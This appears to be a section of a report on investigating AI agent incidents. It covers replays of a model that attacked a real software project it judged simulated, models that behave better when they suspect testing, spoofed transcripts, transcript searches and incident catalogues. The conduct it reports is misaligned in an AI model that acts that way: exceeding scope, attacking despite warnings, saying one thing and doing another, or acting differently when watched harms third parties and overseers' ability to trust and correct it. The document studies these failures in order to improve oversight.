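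It is hard to test whether an agent would mistake a real system for a simulation. Suppose one model classifies its environment as simulated in 95% of simulations and 2% of real systems, while another does so in 95% of both. Each does harm whenever it classifies its environment as simulated. The two models would get the same score in simulated tests, but the second is nearly fifty times as likely to do harm on a real system. Testers could only tell them apart by running them on real systems, which they can't let a model attack.

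A model that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined AISI's incident for the institute and replayed it with several models. Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but they think this may be partly because it more often noted that someone might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

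The direction of the effect therefore depends on what the model suspects. A model that thinks the people around it are actors may deceive them more readily, while one that thinks somebody is grading its conduct may behave unusually well. A tester can read the model's reasoning and sort the runs by what it suspected, though the model may also have had suspicions it didn't state.

An operator can make the test partly real by putting its own server on the internet, outside the agent's scope, and letting the test network reach that one address. An agent that attacks the server and calls it simulated is mistaken, but harms only the operator. A network with a single reachable address still looks odd, so the result won't apply fully to the open internet.

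Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in one, partly because some models also say this in real use. That is sensible for deciding whether to trust a model, but 33% in a simulation can't be taken as the rate in real systems. The problem is smaller for tests of the harness, because whether a rule that refuses connections to unlisted addresses works in the copy doesn't depend on what the agent thinks the copy is.

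### Reconstructing a failure

When a real failure gets past the arrangement, investigators should first suspend automatic deletion and copy the instructions, visible reasoning, tool calls, outputs, harness logs and network logs. They should also record the exact model version and settings, and keep any summaries that replaced earlier parts of the history, because the agent was working from those.

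The harness should write its logs where agents can't change them. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Comparing a transcript with the network log can reveal an action missing from one of them.

Next, investigators should set out, step by step, what was true, what the agent's inputs contained and what the agent concluded. The shop's agent had read the order dates but not the routing configuration, so it could have known that something was odd, but not where the orders came from.

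They should also check whether each piece of evidence supported the agent's conclusion. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 found that a software project contained a file of instructions for an AI programming assistant, and often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it didn't favour either explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion.

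Finally, investigators can resample the run with one fact changed. If the shop's investigators rename the folder to "orders-7" and the agent then checks where the orders come from, the original name probably caused the mistake. If the agent still deletes the orders, the engineer's request may have been enough to cause it. The investigators also need to replay the run with nothing changed, since the agent may not repeat its mistake every time.

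The result of a replay can depend on where it starts. Anthropic replayed the attack that Mythos 5 made on a real software project during AISI's exercise. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when researchers added a warning to its notes that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% with explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari reports that three other models began the attack in between 0% and 13% of replays.

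AISI's researchers started their tests at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. To the summary of the model's earlier work, they added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator that had no internet access answering its tool calls. In separate copies of the tests, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

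Järviniemi and colleagues found that with about four additions, the model more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it attacked in every replay they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models they tested also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of these models, the gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded.

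An investigator who replayed only the start of the attack might have concluded that one more fact would have prevented it. If the investigator had only asked the model questions, they might have concluded that it would stop once it knew the maintainer was real. Investigators should therefore replay an incident from several points and record both the model's answers and its actions.

### Searching for earlier cases

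Where one failure has occurred, there may have been others. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed the January incident. The search relied on AI agents and covered only runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR.

The investigators had made a mistake much like the agents'. They had searched where they believed a connection was possible, but their belief was wrong. They made fewer assumptions in the second search, which covered 481 million transcripts. These included everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, many evaluations unrelated to security, and the logs of sub-agents.

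Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it found every incident. At 95% confidence, the result is consistent with a search that misses up to 53% of such cases. The evidence is weaker still because Anthropic already knew what those four incidents looked like.

Planting altered copies of known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds is a better test than reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts. If reviewers read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first pass discarded and found no incidents, up to 0.1% of the discarded transcripts, or about 470,000, could still contain one. The planted copies have to vary, because a search for claims that the environment is simulated would find Mythos 5's run but miss the January one, in which the early Opus 4.6 never made that claim.

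In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's experience with its own first search is a reason to wait for that update before relying on METR's initial result.

### Independent review

A company that investigates itself chooses where to look and can misjudge its own models. Preparations for METR's review had exposed the January incident before Anthropic announced the agreement. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. If that period began with the announcement on 9 September, it would have ended in early November unless the two sides extended it.

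METR published two other reviews of Anthropic's work that autumn, but neither came from the incident investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on evidence from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The other is the redacted report on the speed of AI development, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust, and they should look for the same disclosure in METR's findings on the incidents.

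On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published their investigations of the attack on the software project. A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, and the two groups shared their findings. Both organisations had something at stake, since AISI had run the exercise and Anthropic had built the model. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

### What incident records can show about frequency

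METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a public catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. A version that predates the July disclosures listed 44 cases and scored each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and for deception. Agents showed both in 25 cases, and in five they took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

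Such a catalogue helps in designing tests, because it shows which failures have happened and how much oversight would have caught them. It can't show how often agents misunderstand their situation. It covers deliberate overreach, so it would leave out the shop's agent, which did exactly what the engineer asked.

The cases are also not a random sample. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated. Companies supplied two anonymously. Of the 24 from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more detail will contribute more cases, so these counts don't show how often Claude models misbehave compared with OpenAI's. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Legally required incident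 reports also leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the occasions on which nothing went wrong. AISI published this count for its exercise, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates are for one difficult exercise with open internet access. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, but dividing seven by the total of 481 million transcripts would be meaningless, because only about 2% of them showed even signs of internet access.

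Operators could produce more useful figures by recording how often an agent takes each type of consequential action and how often the premise behind it turns out to be false when checked. If several operators together reported 30 false premises in 6,000 deletions, another operator could start with a p of 0.5% when deciding whether a deletion should wait, and adjust it as its own records grew.
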